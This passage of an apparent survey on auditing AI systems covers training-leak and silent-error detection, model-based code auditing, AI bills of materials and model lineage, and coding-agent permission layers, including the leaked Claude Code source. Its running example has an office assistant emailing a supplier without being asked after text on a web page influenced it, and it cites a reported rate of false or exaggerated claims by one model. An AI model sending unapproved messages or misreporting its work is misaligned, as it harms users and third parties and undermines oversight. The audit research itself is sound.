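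The tool could process 94 of the notebooks. It reported 41 leaks, of which 40 were real (97.6% precision), and missed 19 of the 59 real leaks (67.8% recall). The paper also gives an accuracy of 92.9%, but that figure counts every case where the tool correctly reported no leak. Unsupported libraries caused six of the misses. Another three occurred because the program saved a model to external storage and loaded it again, which left a gap in the tool's trace. A production stack has the same gap wherever a server loads a weights file.

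The researchers then ran the tool on 107,603 notebooks and got at least one warning for 29.6% of them. Many public notebooks are coursework or hobby projects, so this result is weak evidence about the pipelines of large AI developers. The method also looks only for flows between variables and deliberately leaves out leaks that depend on what the data means, which matters more for language models than for small classifiers. For example, if somebody has copied a test question onto a website and the pretraining data includes that page, the question leaks into training even though no variable in the code connects the test set to the training data.

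### Checking training code while it runs

Some faults are invisible in the source code because they depend on the hardware, the dataset or the number of machines. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 silent errors in model training, faults that spoil the result without stopping the program. Users' code caused 32% of them, the training framework 32%, mathematical routines 12%, hardware 12% and compilers 8%. Most of the reports came from public issue trackers and forums, so the proportions inside a large developer may differ. Still, an auditor who read only the users' code would have missed the causes of about two thirds of these errors.

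One case came from BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that the company Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs. The software split most layers of the model between GPUs but kept full copies of some small layers on several of them, and those copies were supposed to stay identical. A bug in the code that updated the weights applied gradient clipping, a cap on the size of an update, to only one of the copies, so the copies slowly became different. The training error looked normal, and nobody noticed the problem for ten days.

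TrainCheck, which Jiang and colleagues built, looks for such faults by learning rules from training runs that work. It first runs good example programs, such as a library's official tutorials, and records their function calls along with a short fingerprint of the weights at each point. It then tries to fit the recordings to a few rule templates. One template is that two variables always have equal values. Another is that a certain event always happens during a certain call, for instance that a call to the update function should always change the model's weights.

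Most candidate rules hold only some of the time, so TrainCheck looks for a condition that separates the cases where a rule held from those where it failed. If it finds none, it drops the rule. In the recordings for the BLOOM fault, the rule that weights match across GPUs failed 38 times for every time it held. A tool that kept only rules with a high success rate would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that the rule held whenever the GPUs had full copies of a layer, and kept it with that condition.

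The tool then checks the surviving rules, called invariants, while a real training job runs. When the job breaks a rule, the tool reports the rule and the relevant part of the recording. Learning the rules takes little compute compared with the job itself. No rule in the tests was learned from runs with more than four GPUs or 100 training steps, and two GPUs were enough for the BLOOM rule.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, including the BLOOM bug, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one training step of the fault taking effect. Monitors of training error and accuracy caught two between them, and a data-dimension checker caught one. The researchers also ran a repaired version of each program and discounted any alarm that also occurred there, so that a tool could not score well by raising alarms constantly.

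One of the two missed errors made training stop early because the program had miscounted the steps. The other corrupted the model's weights as the program saved them. Both involved ordinary variables that TrainCheck doesn't track, since tracking them all would slow training too much. TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause of ten of the 18 errors it caught and came close for the other eight. TrainCheck also found six errors that nobody had diagnosed before.

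Of the conventional tests, this one comes closest to an audit of a real training stack, because the faults lay in many layers and the tool had to help locate them. But in TrainCheck, a fault is a departure from what good runs do. Reward code that favours tasks ending with a message, as in the supplier's email example, runs as its programmer wrote it, so it would break no invariant. Jiang and colleagues limit their tool to correctness errors and exclude poor choices of training settings.

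Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) use a proof instead of a run-time check for one part of the problem. Their system, TrainVerify, proves that a plan for spreading training over many machines is mathematically equivalent to the developer's specification of the model. An auditor could then rule out the plan as the source of a difference. The proof takes the specification as given, so it cannot show that training to that specification will produce a safe model.

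### Language models as auditors

The tools described so far look for patterns that somebody has defined or that a program has extracted from recordings. Many flaws have no such pattern, because they depend on what the code is for. For example, a payment function may check that a user belongs to the right website but not that the payment is theirs. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) judged that 21 of the 50 security flaws in their test set could not be expressed as a general pattern.

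The tool, CREED, gives a language model one function and a single prompt that takes it through several steps. A sign-in function from the test set shows how these steps work. The function looks up an email address and returns an error if no account has that address. Otherwise, it scrambles the submitted password with a hash function, compares the result with the stored version, and returns the same error if they differ.

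The model first lists the actions in the code, from single operations up to the purpose of the whole function. The relevant action here is returning the same error in both cases. Next, the model infers the belief behind the action, that an attacker can't tell an unknown address from a wrong password. It judges whether the belief is reasonable, which it is here because identical errors are standard practice. It then looks for conditions under which the belief would fail. The function hashes a password only if the account exists, so a wrong password may take noticeably longer to reject than an unknown address. An attacker who times the responses could then find out who has an account. The last step turns such findings into a report that explains the cause and the circumstances.

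Liu and Böhme took their cases from flaws that became public between September 2025 and March 2026, after the training cutoff of their main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They sampled functions until they had confirmed by hand that 50 of them contained the root cause of a known flaw. The functions came from 45 projects in ten programming languages. A finding counted as a match only if its explanation agreed with the public description and the fix. The researchers used a second model, GPT-5.4, to judge this and checked every match it accepted.

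| Method | Known flaws explained (of 50) | Recall | Findings in total | Findings per flaw explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit, a model-assisted pattern checker | 1 | 0.02 | 8 | 8.0 |
| VulTrial, several models that debate findings | 21 | 0.42 | 69 | 3.3 |
| Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | 27 | 0.54 | 141 | 5.2 |
| Similar prompt with the model's thinking mode on | 34 | 0.68 | 384 | 11.3 |
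| CREED | 39 | 0.78 | 310 | 7.9 |

All five methods used the same model, so the differences come from the instructions and the surrounding software. RepoAudit's score is low partly because it supports the type and language of only two of the 50 flaws. CREED had the highest recall both on the flaws without a general pattern (15 of 21) and on the rest (24 of 29).

The model might give the same warning about any sign-in function, so a warning that matches a known flaw doesn't show that the model detected the flaw in the code. Liu and Böhme therefore also ran each method on the repaired version. For 33 of the 50 functions, CREED explained the flaw in the original and no longer reported it after the repair. For six, it reported the same flaw in both versions.

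Precision is harder to measure, because a finding that matches no known flaw may still describe a real one. The researchers read the first finding for each function and judged 37 of 50 to be real, a precision of 0.74. Fourteen of the 37 were flaws they had not been looking for. Ten of the 13 false alarms described a danger that code elsewhere in the program already prevented. CREED could not take that code into account because it reads one function at a time.

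Removing the step that lists actions from the prompt lowered recall from 0.78 to 0.60. Removing either the reasonableness check or the search for failure conditions lowered it to 0.66. Using VulTrial's debating models to filter CREED's reports cut the findings per explained flaw from 7.9 to 2.8, but recall dropped to 0.36. An auditor who wants to rule out causes would do better with the longer, unfiltered list.

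Liu and Böhme traced each of the 11 misses to the step that went wrong. In three cases the model overlooked the relevant action, and in another three it failed to find the condition that made the flaw exploitable. One miss came from a wrong belief and one from a wrong judgement of reasonableness. In another, every step was right but the final report omitted the finding. In the last two, the judging model rejected correct explanations, so the true recall was probably 41 of 50 (0.82).

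Some of the misses would have been hard for any reader of the code to avoid. In one program, a user with permission to share files could share a file they had no permission to download. Whether that is a flaw depends on the program's access policy, which was not stated in the function.

### From finding flaws to explaining behaviour

CREED's method could help with auditing the harness of an AI assistant. Given the function that sent the summary to the supplier, a model might identify the action as sending email without approval, and the belief as "the user wants every message that the assistant writes". It might then flag that text on a web page can influence what the assistant writes. That would be a good lead, but 0.78 is not the chance that such a lead is right.

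Liu and Böhme gave the tool a function they knew contained a flaw, whereas an auditor who starts from a behaviour must first find the right part of the stack. CREED produced about six findings per function. At that rate, a codebase of 10,000 functions would yield some 62,000 findings, most of them unrelated to the email. Slicing could shorten the list, within the limits of the call graph.

Each flaw in the test also came with a public description and a repair, so a judge could compare an explanation with both. Memory errors are often even easier to confirm, because the right input crashes the program. When the assistant sends an unwanted email in 12% of runs, there is no crash to confirm an explanation. The system prompt, the web page and the approval list may all seem like plausible causes, and only experiments that replace them can show how much each contributes.

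Analysing one function at a time is a bigger handicap in tracing system behaviour than in searching for security flaws. The false alarms show that CREED can't detect a safeguard in another part of the program, so it would also miss a filter that hides a bug in the sampling code, as in the earlier example of masking. Rule-based scanners don't fill this gap. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) sets out 15 checks for code that conceals its own failures, such as a function that reports success after failing to save a record. Parris's scanner automates 13 of them, but he leaves two to human reviewers, including the check for whether an output has a traceable source.

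Policy is also less likely to be in the code of an AI product than in that of a file-sharing program. A rule such as "don't contact third parties without being asked" may exist only in a document, or only in the model's training examples. An auditor would have to supply the rule before a tool could flag the email as a fault.

When code relies on a learned component, a reader can at most state clearly what the code assumes about it. A tool like CREED could infer from the filter threshold in the chat service that the programmer expected harmful replies to score above 0.8. It could also suggest harmful replies that might score lower, such as those in a rare language, for the auditor to run through the filter.

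## Dependency tracing and inventories of components

Slicing, call graphs and code-reading models work on code that an auditor already has. Before using them, the auditor needs to know what the product contains, much of which will come from outside the developer's codebase. Dependency tracing identifies the components that each part was built from. A bill of materials records the results in a machine-readable list.

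### Packages, lock files and images

For ordinary software, the tracing starts with the package manifest, a file that lists the libraries a program needs. A manifest often allows a range of versions, such as "2.0 or later", so two builds made a month apart from the same manifest can contain different code. A lock file records the exact versions that the installer chose, including those of transitive dependencies, the libraries that the listed libraries need in turn. It usually also stores a hash of each package, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the contents. With the lock file from the day of the supplier's email, an auditor could reinstall the same libraries.

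Bhardwaj extends lock files to agent skills. His tool chooses a set of versions that satisfies every skill's requirements and records the result of its security analysis next to each one. Choosing the versions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but the tool handled graphs of 1,000 nodes in a median of 27 milliseconds. Bhardwaj illustrates the need for such records with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework whose marketplace requires no review or signature. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 listed there.

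A container image bundles a program with the libraries and operating-system files it runs on. It is better evidence of what a company installed on its servers than a manifest is, though a program can still download more files after it starts.

Models often appear in neither the manifest nor the lock file, because code can load a model by passing its name as text to a library function. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) searched the code-hosting site GitHub for the names of models from Hugging Face, the dominant public repository of models. The names appeared in Python files from 194,674 projects. The researchers found calls that load the models in 167,959 of these, so about one in seven projects mentioned a model without visibly loading it. Hosted models are harder to identify, because the customer has no file to hash and the provider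 may change the weights without changing the name.

### Lineage of models and datasets

Models can also be derived from other models. A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of a base model, and a merged model combines the weights of several, but a distilled model need not reuse any weights. Dataset lineage covers where the examples came from and which programs or models generated, filtered or rewrote them.

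*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduces ModSleuth, which uses a coding agent to trace the models and datasets a release depends on. The agent reads the release's papers, code and model cards (the pages that describe each model), then does the same for every model and dataset they mention. It recovered 1,060 dependencies for four unusually well-documented releases. Including links found while investigating other parts of the dependency graph brings the total to 1,654. Of that total, 350 are operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it, and only 28 are links between a model and another whose weights it descends from. An auditor who traced only base models would miss most of the ways earlier models shaped these releases.

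A model can depend on another through several intermediate steps. SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, was trained on FineMath, a mathematics dataset. A classifier trained on ratings from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct selected the web pages in FineMath. SmolLM3's model card doesn't mention Llama. In other releases, the evidence of a dependency is only in code. For example, a published data mixture for one of Nvidia's models contains placeholder rows, which a separate script replaces with data from elsewhere.

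The graph can also reveal links between tests and training that a static analyser would miss. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3 on prompts with constraints drawn from the IFEval benchmark, and also reports the model's score on IFEval. Adhikesaven and colleagues caution that many such links are not direct leaks of test data.

Nobody has a complete dependency graph to check ModSleuth against. The researchers tried to build one by hand and spent many hours on a single model without coming close to finishing. They therefore counted a link only if a second program, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the cited pages and marked it as verified. ModSleuth's agent and Sonnet both come from Anthropic, so they may misread some pages in the same way. The method finds only disclosed links, so its totals are a lower bound.

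### Formats and official guidance

The two main formats that cover AI are SPDX, developed under the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. SPDX 3.0 has an AI profile, with fields for a model's training settings, limitations and safety risks. Its dataset profile describes how people collected and processed the data, and a "trained on" relationship links a model to its dataset. The CycloneDX version, ML-BOM, lists a model as a type of component and attaches a model card to it.

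*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with its own list of security needs and found that SPDX covered more of them. Neither format had a dedicated place for quantisation, for adapters (small sets of weights added to a model) or for checks on the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Two deployments could therefore behave differently and still have the same inventory.

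Most inventories also depend on what people wrote down. According to *AIBoMGen* (2026), mainstream training platforms mostly favour ease of use over the ability to verify a run. The system it describes creates a signed inventory while the model trains, which reduces the chance of later mistakes or edits.

In May 2026 the G7 cybersecurity agencies and the European Commission published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials (G7, 2026). CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) reports that the list covers models, datasets, software, providers and licences, and that it isn't mandatory. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the guidance describes such an inventory as "not sufficient" for security unless it is connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. In July the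 US agency CISA and its partners issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which covers software in general and replaces a US list from 2021.

### An inventory for the office assistant

The following table is an invented inventory for the assistant that emailed the supplier.

| Entry | Version | Supplier | Declared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 4.2 | Developer | Contains the entries below |
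| Agent harness | 2.1.0 | Open-source project | Needs the mail library |
| Mail library | 0.9.3 | Open-source project | None |
| Mail skill | 1.4 | Independent programmer | Needs the mail library |
| Server image | Hash 7c1e… | Hosting company | Contains the model server |
| Assistant model | March release | Developer | Fine-tuned from the base model on the office dialogues |
| Base model | 1.0 | Second company | Training data not stated |
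| Office dialogues | 3 | Data contractor | Source not stated |
| System prompt | Hash e09b… | Developer | None |

If someone finds a flaw in mail library 0.9.3, the developer can see at once that the harness and the mail skill both use it. The second company could likewise ask its customers to search their inventories for base model 1.0.

Comparing two inventories can also narrow a search. Suppose the unrequested emails began with version 4.2, and its inventory differs from version 4.1's only in the mail skill and the office dialogues. The auditor would test those two first, but couldn't yet rule out other causes. The inventories omit the harness's approval list, so comparing them wouldn't reveal an edit to it.

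The inventory doesn't show whether the assistant used the mail skill in this conversation, which only a log could establish. The hash of the system prompt shows whether the text changed, but the auditor needs the text itself to find out whether it mentions business partners.

### What public repositories declare

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) generated inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. A licence appeared in 73.1% of the inventories, a training dataset in 39.4%, technical limitations in 16.7% and a safety-risk assessment in 9.8%. Almost all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. No inventory had an entry for intended use. Since this is a standard topic for model cards, the omission may be due to the program that generated the inventories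 rather than the publishers.

Many models have no declared parent. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier survey by Horwitz and colleagues that found no documented parentage for more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face. Some of these will have no parent, because their developers trained them from scratch. Jewitt and colleagues tried to link 152,246 models to named datasets, using models that at least one user had "liked" and the ancestors of those models. They could link only 39,942 (26%), even when they counted datasets declared by an ancestor.

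It is much harder to find out how often a declaration is wrong. A program can count blank fields, but detecting a false parent takes independent evidence of the true one, and Hugging Face does not verify the field. The available figures are indirect:

- Jewitt and colleagues could match only 10,193 of 12,514 dataset names to a dataset on the site.
- They also examined 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence, and 95.8% lacked the full licence text. The label may still be what the publisher intended, but a user can't rely on it alone.
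- In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), the text of the model card named the correct base model in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases, after the benchmark's creators had removed the structured fields.

None of these is an error rate for declared parents.

Comparing weights can fill some of the gaps. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared Meta's Llama 2 with three documented derivatives and seven models of the same design that other developers had trained independently. The derivatives scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336 for similarity, while every independent model scored within 0.00005 of zero. The gap is wide, although ten models is a small sample. *modelDNA* also estimates the proportion each parent contributed to a merged model. Its thresholds are cautious because falsely accusing a developer of copying is worse than missing a match.

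### How far a fault can spread

A flaw in a popular library can reach far beyond the programs that use it directly. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) traced 180 known security flaws through a map of software dependencies. The flaws reached a mean of 142 entries each at the map's second layer, but the median was 5, so a few flaws account for most of the spread. One flaw in `transformers`, a library for running language models, directly affected 16 packages and eventually reached 1,336 entries.

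*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched GitHub projects for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, for instance because their files could run hidden code when loaded. It found mentions of 3,757 of these models in 5,040 projects. Because these counts come from name searches, they probably include some projects that never load the models. The most-mentioned model was a test file used mainly in automated checks.

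Outside testing, the most frequently mentioned model was a sentiment classifier, which appeared in 449 projects and 82 public web applications. Five projects had also included it in container images. Only four of its 24 fine-tuned descendants had moved to a safer file format. Across the whole set, 136 flagged models had 419 declared descendants, 43 of which the database had also flagged.

These figures measure exposure to security flaws, which can spread differently from learned behaviour. Saving the weights in a safer format removes the hidden code but does not change the model's learned behaviour. The share of descendants with a flagged file is therefore a poor guide to how often a fine-tuned model inherits a tendency such as forwarding emails.

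### The argument about cascading effects

Neumann and Singh argue that the behaviour of an AI system compounds as components pass their outputs to one another, often across company boundaries. They call this a cascade. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a crisis, another model writes a matching reply, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file.

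Each component may have worked as its maker intended. Testing the classifier on single messages might not reveal a problem, because the escalation depends on the messages the database added.

Data support the claim that many organisations contribute to a system. In each of the four releases that Adhikesaven and colleagues traced, between 75% and 82% of the verified links led to models or datasets from outside the developer's organisation. Even the original developers did not know about some of the links, which supports the claim that no single party sees the whole chain. However, all four releases are unusually open, so the proportions may differ at companies that publish less.

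The evidence that effects compound is weaker. Neumann and Singh report no experiments of their own and rely mainly on invented cases. They cite a finding that performance degrades along chains of small models, but a loss of accuracy is not the same as a new safety problem. Their claim that current audits mostly examine models or finished applications rests on a brief literature review that does not count the audits in each group.

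Neumann and Singh also go further than their evidence when they write that unintended failures become "inevitable" if components interact in ways that no single party can observe. A harness with a proven approval check on its only route to the mail server will block an unapproved email whatever happens upstream. Neumann and Singh themselves accept that some components remain separable. To test for a cascade in the chatbot, an auditor could try all four combinations of message history and crisis classifier, as in the earlier example of masking. The two interact if removing both changes the number of reports by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

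### Inherited traits with no declared link

Even a complete inventory shows only which components are present. Two assistants could be built on the same base model, and only one of them might email suppliers without being asked. To find out whether the base model contributes to this, the auditor would have to replace it and measure how the behaviour changes.

The inventory may also omit the source of a trait. Suppose the data contractor generated the office dialogues with a third company's model, which habitually copied in the other party. Models can pick up traits from generated training data, so the assistant could learn this habit even though the inventory entry reads only "source not stated". Comparing weights would not reveal the connection either. *Training Leaves Traces* classes distilled models as non-descendants because they inherit no weights, and Adhikesaven and colleagues note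 that generated or filtered data leaves little or no trace in a model's weights. The auditor would have to ask the contractor how it produced the dialogues, or have the developer retrain the assistant without them and check whether the emails stop.

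## Studies of released, leaked and reverse-engineered code

Outsiders usually can't question a data contractor or have a developer retrain a model, but they may be able to read part of a product's code. Some developers publish their code, at least one has exposed it by accident, and a skilled reader can reverse-engineer a program without its source code. Few researchers do this. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code directly. Studies of coding agents, a social network's recommendation system and diesel-car engine software show how much researchers can learn this way.

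### Eleven coding agents

Coding agents edit and run software on a user's computer, and many developers publish their harnesses. Barbaste and colleagues read the source of eleven such systems, about four million lines of Python, TypeScript and Rust. Four came from companies that also make models: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. The other seven were open-source projects. The researchers used a fixed version of each system, so anyone can retrieve the same files and check a claim, except for Claude Code, whose source came from a leak.

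The researchers examined all the systems under the same seven headings: the agent loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, coordination of several agents, and extensions. To find the safety logic, they looked in each codebase for whatever determines which actions run, need approval or are forbidden, and for the code that isolates running commands. Using the same headings also reveals what a system lacks. For example, Pi, a deliberately small agent, has no built-in sandbox. Its developers argue in the documentation that users could mistake a partial one for a real security boundary.

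The permission logic was in a different place in almost every product. Codex keeps it in rule files written in Starlark, a small programming language. Each rule names the start of a command and marks it as allowed, forbidden or needing approval, and it can include examples that the harness checks when it loads the file. Gemini CLI has four approval modes and a policy file for its sandbox. Mistral Vibe sets defaults in agent profiles, which individual tools can override. OpenCode parses each shell command before checking it against the permission rules.

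Several of the agents pass a proposed action through more than one layer. The table shows six of them.

| Agent | Written rules | Judgement by a model | Isolation of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Hooks (checks that run at set events) | Classifier | Optional |
| Codex | Rule files and hooks | Reviewer for actions that would need approval | Built in |
| Gemini CLI | Approval modes and policy files | None | Built in |
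| OpenHands | Pattern checks and named safety rules | The agent's own risk rating, with an outside service available | Containers or remote machines |
| Mistral Vibe | Profiles, patterns and hooks | None | None built in |
| OpenCode | Layered rules for parsed commands | None | None built in |

Reading the code shows how the layers fit together, whatever the models do. OpenHands can combine the verdicts of several checkers by taking the most severe, and it treats a broken checker as a report of high risk. Codex counts it as a refusal if the reviewing model fails to answer in time or in the right format. These rules are ordinary code, like the approval check in the earlier example of a provable harness. The code doesn't determine which actions the reviewing model will approve.

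Barbaste and colleagues also found that none of the eleven agents runs on a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain, because each developer wrote its own loop. This helps an auditor, since the central control flow is in the product's own files and not in a library that an analyser might leave out. The researchers checked each project's list of dependencies and searched the code for import statements, then repeated the search three months later. They did not trace plugins that load while the program runs, so they could have missed a framework loaded that way, just as a call graph that ignores reflection can miss calls.

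### What changed in three months

The first edition of the study, in April 2026, covered eight of the systems. The researchers kept copies of that code and compared them with the July versions, except for Claude Code, for which they had no source newer than March. Codex had grown from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million, so at least two-fifths of the July code was new. Mistral Vibe had grown by 77%. Codex had also added its reviewing model during the quarter, so an April audit would have missed that layer of its permission system.

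Barbaste and colleagues report that behavioural rules had moved from prompts into configuration. The newest Codex prompts no longer told the model not to commit code (record a change in the project's history), and the harness used feature flags instead. Mistral had deleted a similar "Never Commit" rule and rewritten its prompt around an order of precedence for instructions. The researchers suggest that models have learned such norms and that harnesses can now enforce policy better. They base this on a handful of examples and don't count how many rules moved.

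Moving a rule into configuration can make behaviour easier to trace, because the harness can enforce it, but the setting's value may be stored outside the source code. In Codex, an employer can impose limits through device management or files delivered from the cloud. OpenAI also sends prompts for each model from a server, so they can change without a new release. Mistral tested different versions of its prompt by sending them from its servers, so two users of the same release could have had different instructions.

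If a model has learned a norm, deleting the rule from its prompt may change nothing. An auditor who compared only the prompts would think a safeguard had been removed, even though the behaviour remained in the weights. A prompt can also contain an instruction to counteract something the model learned, such as the one about creature words in Codex's published prompt. In both cases, the auditor would have to run the model with and without the instruction to measure its effect.

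The study did not measure its recall, but its second edition corrected several mistakes in the first. In April the researchers had described Codex's rules as TOML, a configuration format, when the files had always been in Starlark. They had also overstated what one of Mistral Vibe's editing functions did. Their conclusion that very large agents tend to have built-in sandboxes no longer held after they added two large agents without one.

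Barbaste and colleagues state that they read the code and did not run the systems against each other. Their comparisons involve judgement, and they give no line numbers because the code changes so fast. They consider Claude Code the weakest part of the study because its official program had changed since the leaked copy. They expect counts of tools and features to go out of date within weeks, but the division into subsystems has so far lasted.

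In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) studied thirteen open-source coding agents, similarly deriving his categories from code rather than documentation. He required readable source in a public repository, which ruled out Claude Code. His taxonomy has twelve dimensions in three layers: how the agent controls its work, how it reaches tools and the computer around it, and how it manages resources such as memory. Only one dimension, the isolation of running commands, corresponds to Barbaste and colleagues' safety heading. The taxonomy can therefore help an auditor determine whether a command ran in a sandbox, but not why the harness approved it.

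Rombaut found that most agents combine several kinds of loop, for example one that plans before acting and another that retries after a failed test. Several routes may therefore lead to the same tool call, and an auditor has to check the permissions on each. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) has since applied his categories to Codex, OpenCode and a research prototype called Ark, which suggests that other researchers can use them on systems he did not design them for.

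### The exposed source of Claude Code

The leaked copy of Claude Code came from a packaging mistake. Programmers write a product like this in many files, with comments and descriptive names. A build tool translates the files, joins them and shortens the names, so a function called `askForApproval` might become `a`. A source map is a file that links positions in the compact version to positions in the original. If the program fails at character 80,000, a debugger can use the map to find the original file and line.

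A source map may hold only positions, or also the full text of the original files. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper about checks to run before publishing software, calls the first a minor leak and the second a complete disclosure. It also explains that a review of the source repository would not have caught Anthropic's mistake, because the map was a normal product of the build and the fault was in what went into the published package.

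According to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a source map on 30 March 2026. Chaofan Shou, an intern at another company, found the source map and made the code public. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* says the file pointed to an archive of the source on Anthropic's cloud storage. Anthropic told Axios that human error in packaging had caused the release and that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies of the code.

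*Inside Claude Code* reports over 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, which Axios rounds to 500,000. Line counts can vary much more than that, depending on whether they include blank lines, comments, tests, generated files and the user interface. In OpenCode, for example, about three-fifths of the non-test code belongs to its apps and other client software rather than the harness. A line count is therefore a poor guide to how much safety logic a product contains.

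The exposed code contained more than 40 tools, including ones for reading files and running commands. Each tool separately defines how to validate a request, check permission and display the result. Barbaste and colleagues describe three stages in the permission system: hooks, then a model acting as a classifier, then a dialog with the user. If an agent working in the background can't show the dialog, the system refuses any action that reaches that stage.

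An auditor can read the code to follow an action through the hooks and see what happens after each possible verdict from the classifier, but not why the classifier reaches a particular verdict. Suppose the office assistant in the earlier example had used such a classifier before emailing the supplier. The code would show that the email needed the classifier's approval, and a log might show that the classifier gave it. To find out why, the auditor would need to send the classifier variations of the request, perhaps with a different recipient or without the sentence from the supplier's page.

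The code also contained features that customers could not use. Flags set to "false" in the published build disabled several of them, including an agent that would run constantly in the background. Finding a function in a codebase therefore does not show that it affects the product. An analyser that does not check the value of a flag would include the function in a slice even if no customer's copy could run it.

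*Inside Claude Code* reports that the files also referred to unreleased models, and put the rate of false or exaggerated claims at about 30% for one version of a model, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Source code can therefore contain evidence of a learned behaviour and of how common the developer found it. But the article doesn't explain how Anthropic measured the rate, and the numbers alone don't show what in training raised it.

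### X's recommendation code

X, formerly Twitter, has several times published code for the system that chooses posts for its "For You" feed. The releases matter to AI auditing because the company replaced written rules with trained models over successive releases. When the first release came out in March 2023, X's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that outsiders would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see.

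The 2023 code showed how the feed worked as a sequence of steps. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which rebuilds this pipeline to study how false stories spread, describes an initial selection of about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts that the user follows. Trained models then predicted how likely the user was to like each post, reply to it and so on. The system combined the predictions into a score:

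score = Σ_i w_i p_i

where p_i is the predicted probability of action i and w_i is the weight that X gave to that action. Negative feedback, such as marking a post as uninteresting, also had a high weight, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out.

Outsiders could calculate some consequences of this formula. According to the list of weights published with the release, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose that post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has chances of 20% and 0.1%. If a like has a weight of 1 and no other actions count, A scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 and B scores 0.20 + 0.027 = 0.227. Post A ranks higher, although B is twice as likely to get a like.

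The code X released did not include the trained models that produced the probabilities for real users and posts. The company could also change the weights at any time, and the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that X had already updated the published list once. Musk said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the public repository then received only two substantial updates, in July 2023 and September 2025.

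Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 version, about 615,000 lines of code. They traced the finished feed back through the components that produced it, much as a slicing tool traces back from an output. At each step they checked that the running product could reach the code. They used Claude models to help find definitions and trace references, then verified every claim about the code themselves.

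One study recorded a dead end wherever code on a live route depended on something missing from the release. It found 13 dead ends and sorted components into four classes by how much of each a reader could see.

| Class | What a reader can see | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | Formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale of 0 to 100 | 0 |
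| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | Factor that lowers scores for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow | 3 |
| III, interface only | A call to a service or model, and the signals it returns | Labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts | 6 |
| IV, opaque | A name | Internal list of "evergreen" posts | 4 |

A single post can pass through several of these classes. Bekavac and Mayer traced how the system handles a reply by a paying, verified author before showing it to a user who doesn't follow that author. A fixed rule removes any post older than 48 hours. An external model called Navi then predicts 15 kinds of engagement. The code multiplies the resulting score by 0.75 because the user doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56.25% of the original score. Both factors are defaults that X can override.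 The release also sets all 30 ranking weights to zero by default, so the formula as published gives every post a score of zero.

The treatment of verified authors shows how a written rule can turn into a learned one. The 2023 code multiplied their scores by 4 for followers and by 2 for other users, and anyone could read those numbers. In the 2025 code, these boosts were either gone or in parts that no longer ran. Verification was still an input to Navi, whose trained weights could raise or lower the score by any amount. Bekavac and Mayer propose testing the model on matched posts that differ only in the author's status. An auditor would use the same kind of replacement experiment on an assistant's system prompt.

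Old code created false leads. The release included 2023 pipelines that the new feed no longer used, and their files referenced 36 parameters that the release did not define. All 36 were defined in the July 2023 version, and some were switches for filtering out posts from "competitor" accounts. Without the check on which code could run, an auditor might have accused X of using a filter it had abandoned.

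The audit also tested a code comment which says that political labels don't affect recommendations. Grok, when switched on, attaches such a label to each post. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking model in the release that uses the label. However, the code can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it showed to each user. Services outside the release might read those logs, so the audit supports the comment only for the published part of the system.

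Publishing Grok's prompts and weights would not be enough to investigate a past decision, because a language model may label the same post differently when it runs again. X stores and reuses each label, so an auditor would also need the stored labels. Bekavac and Mayer also acknowledge that their check for live code is static, so even if X runs the code it published, they can't tell which optional parts are switched on or how often a mechanism affects what people see.

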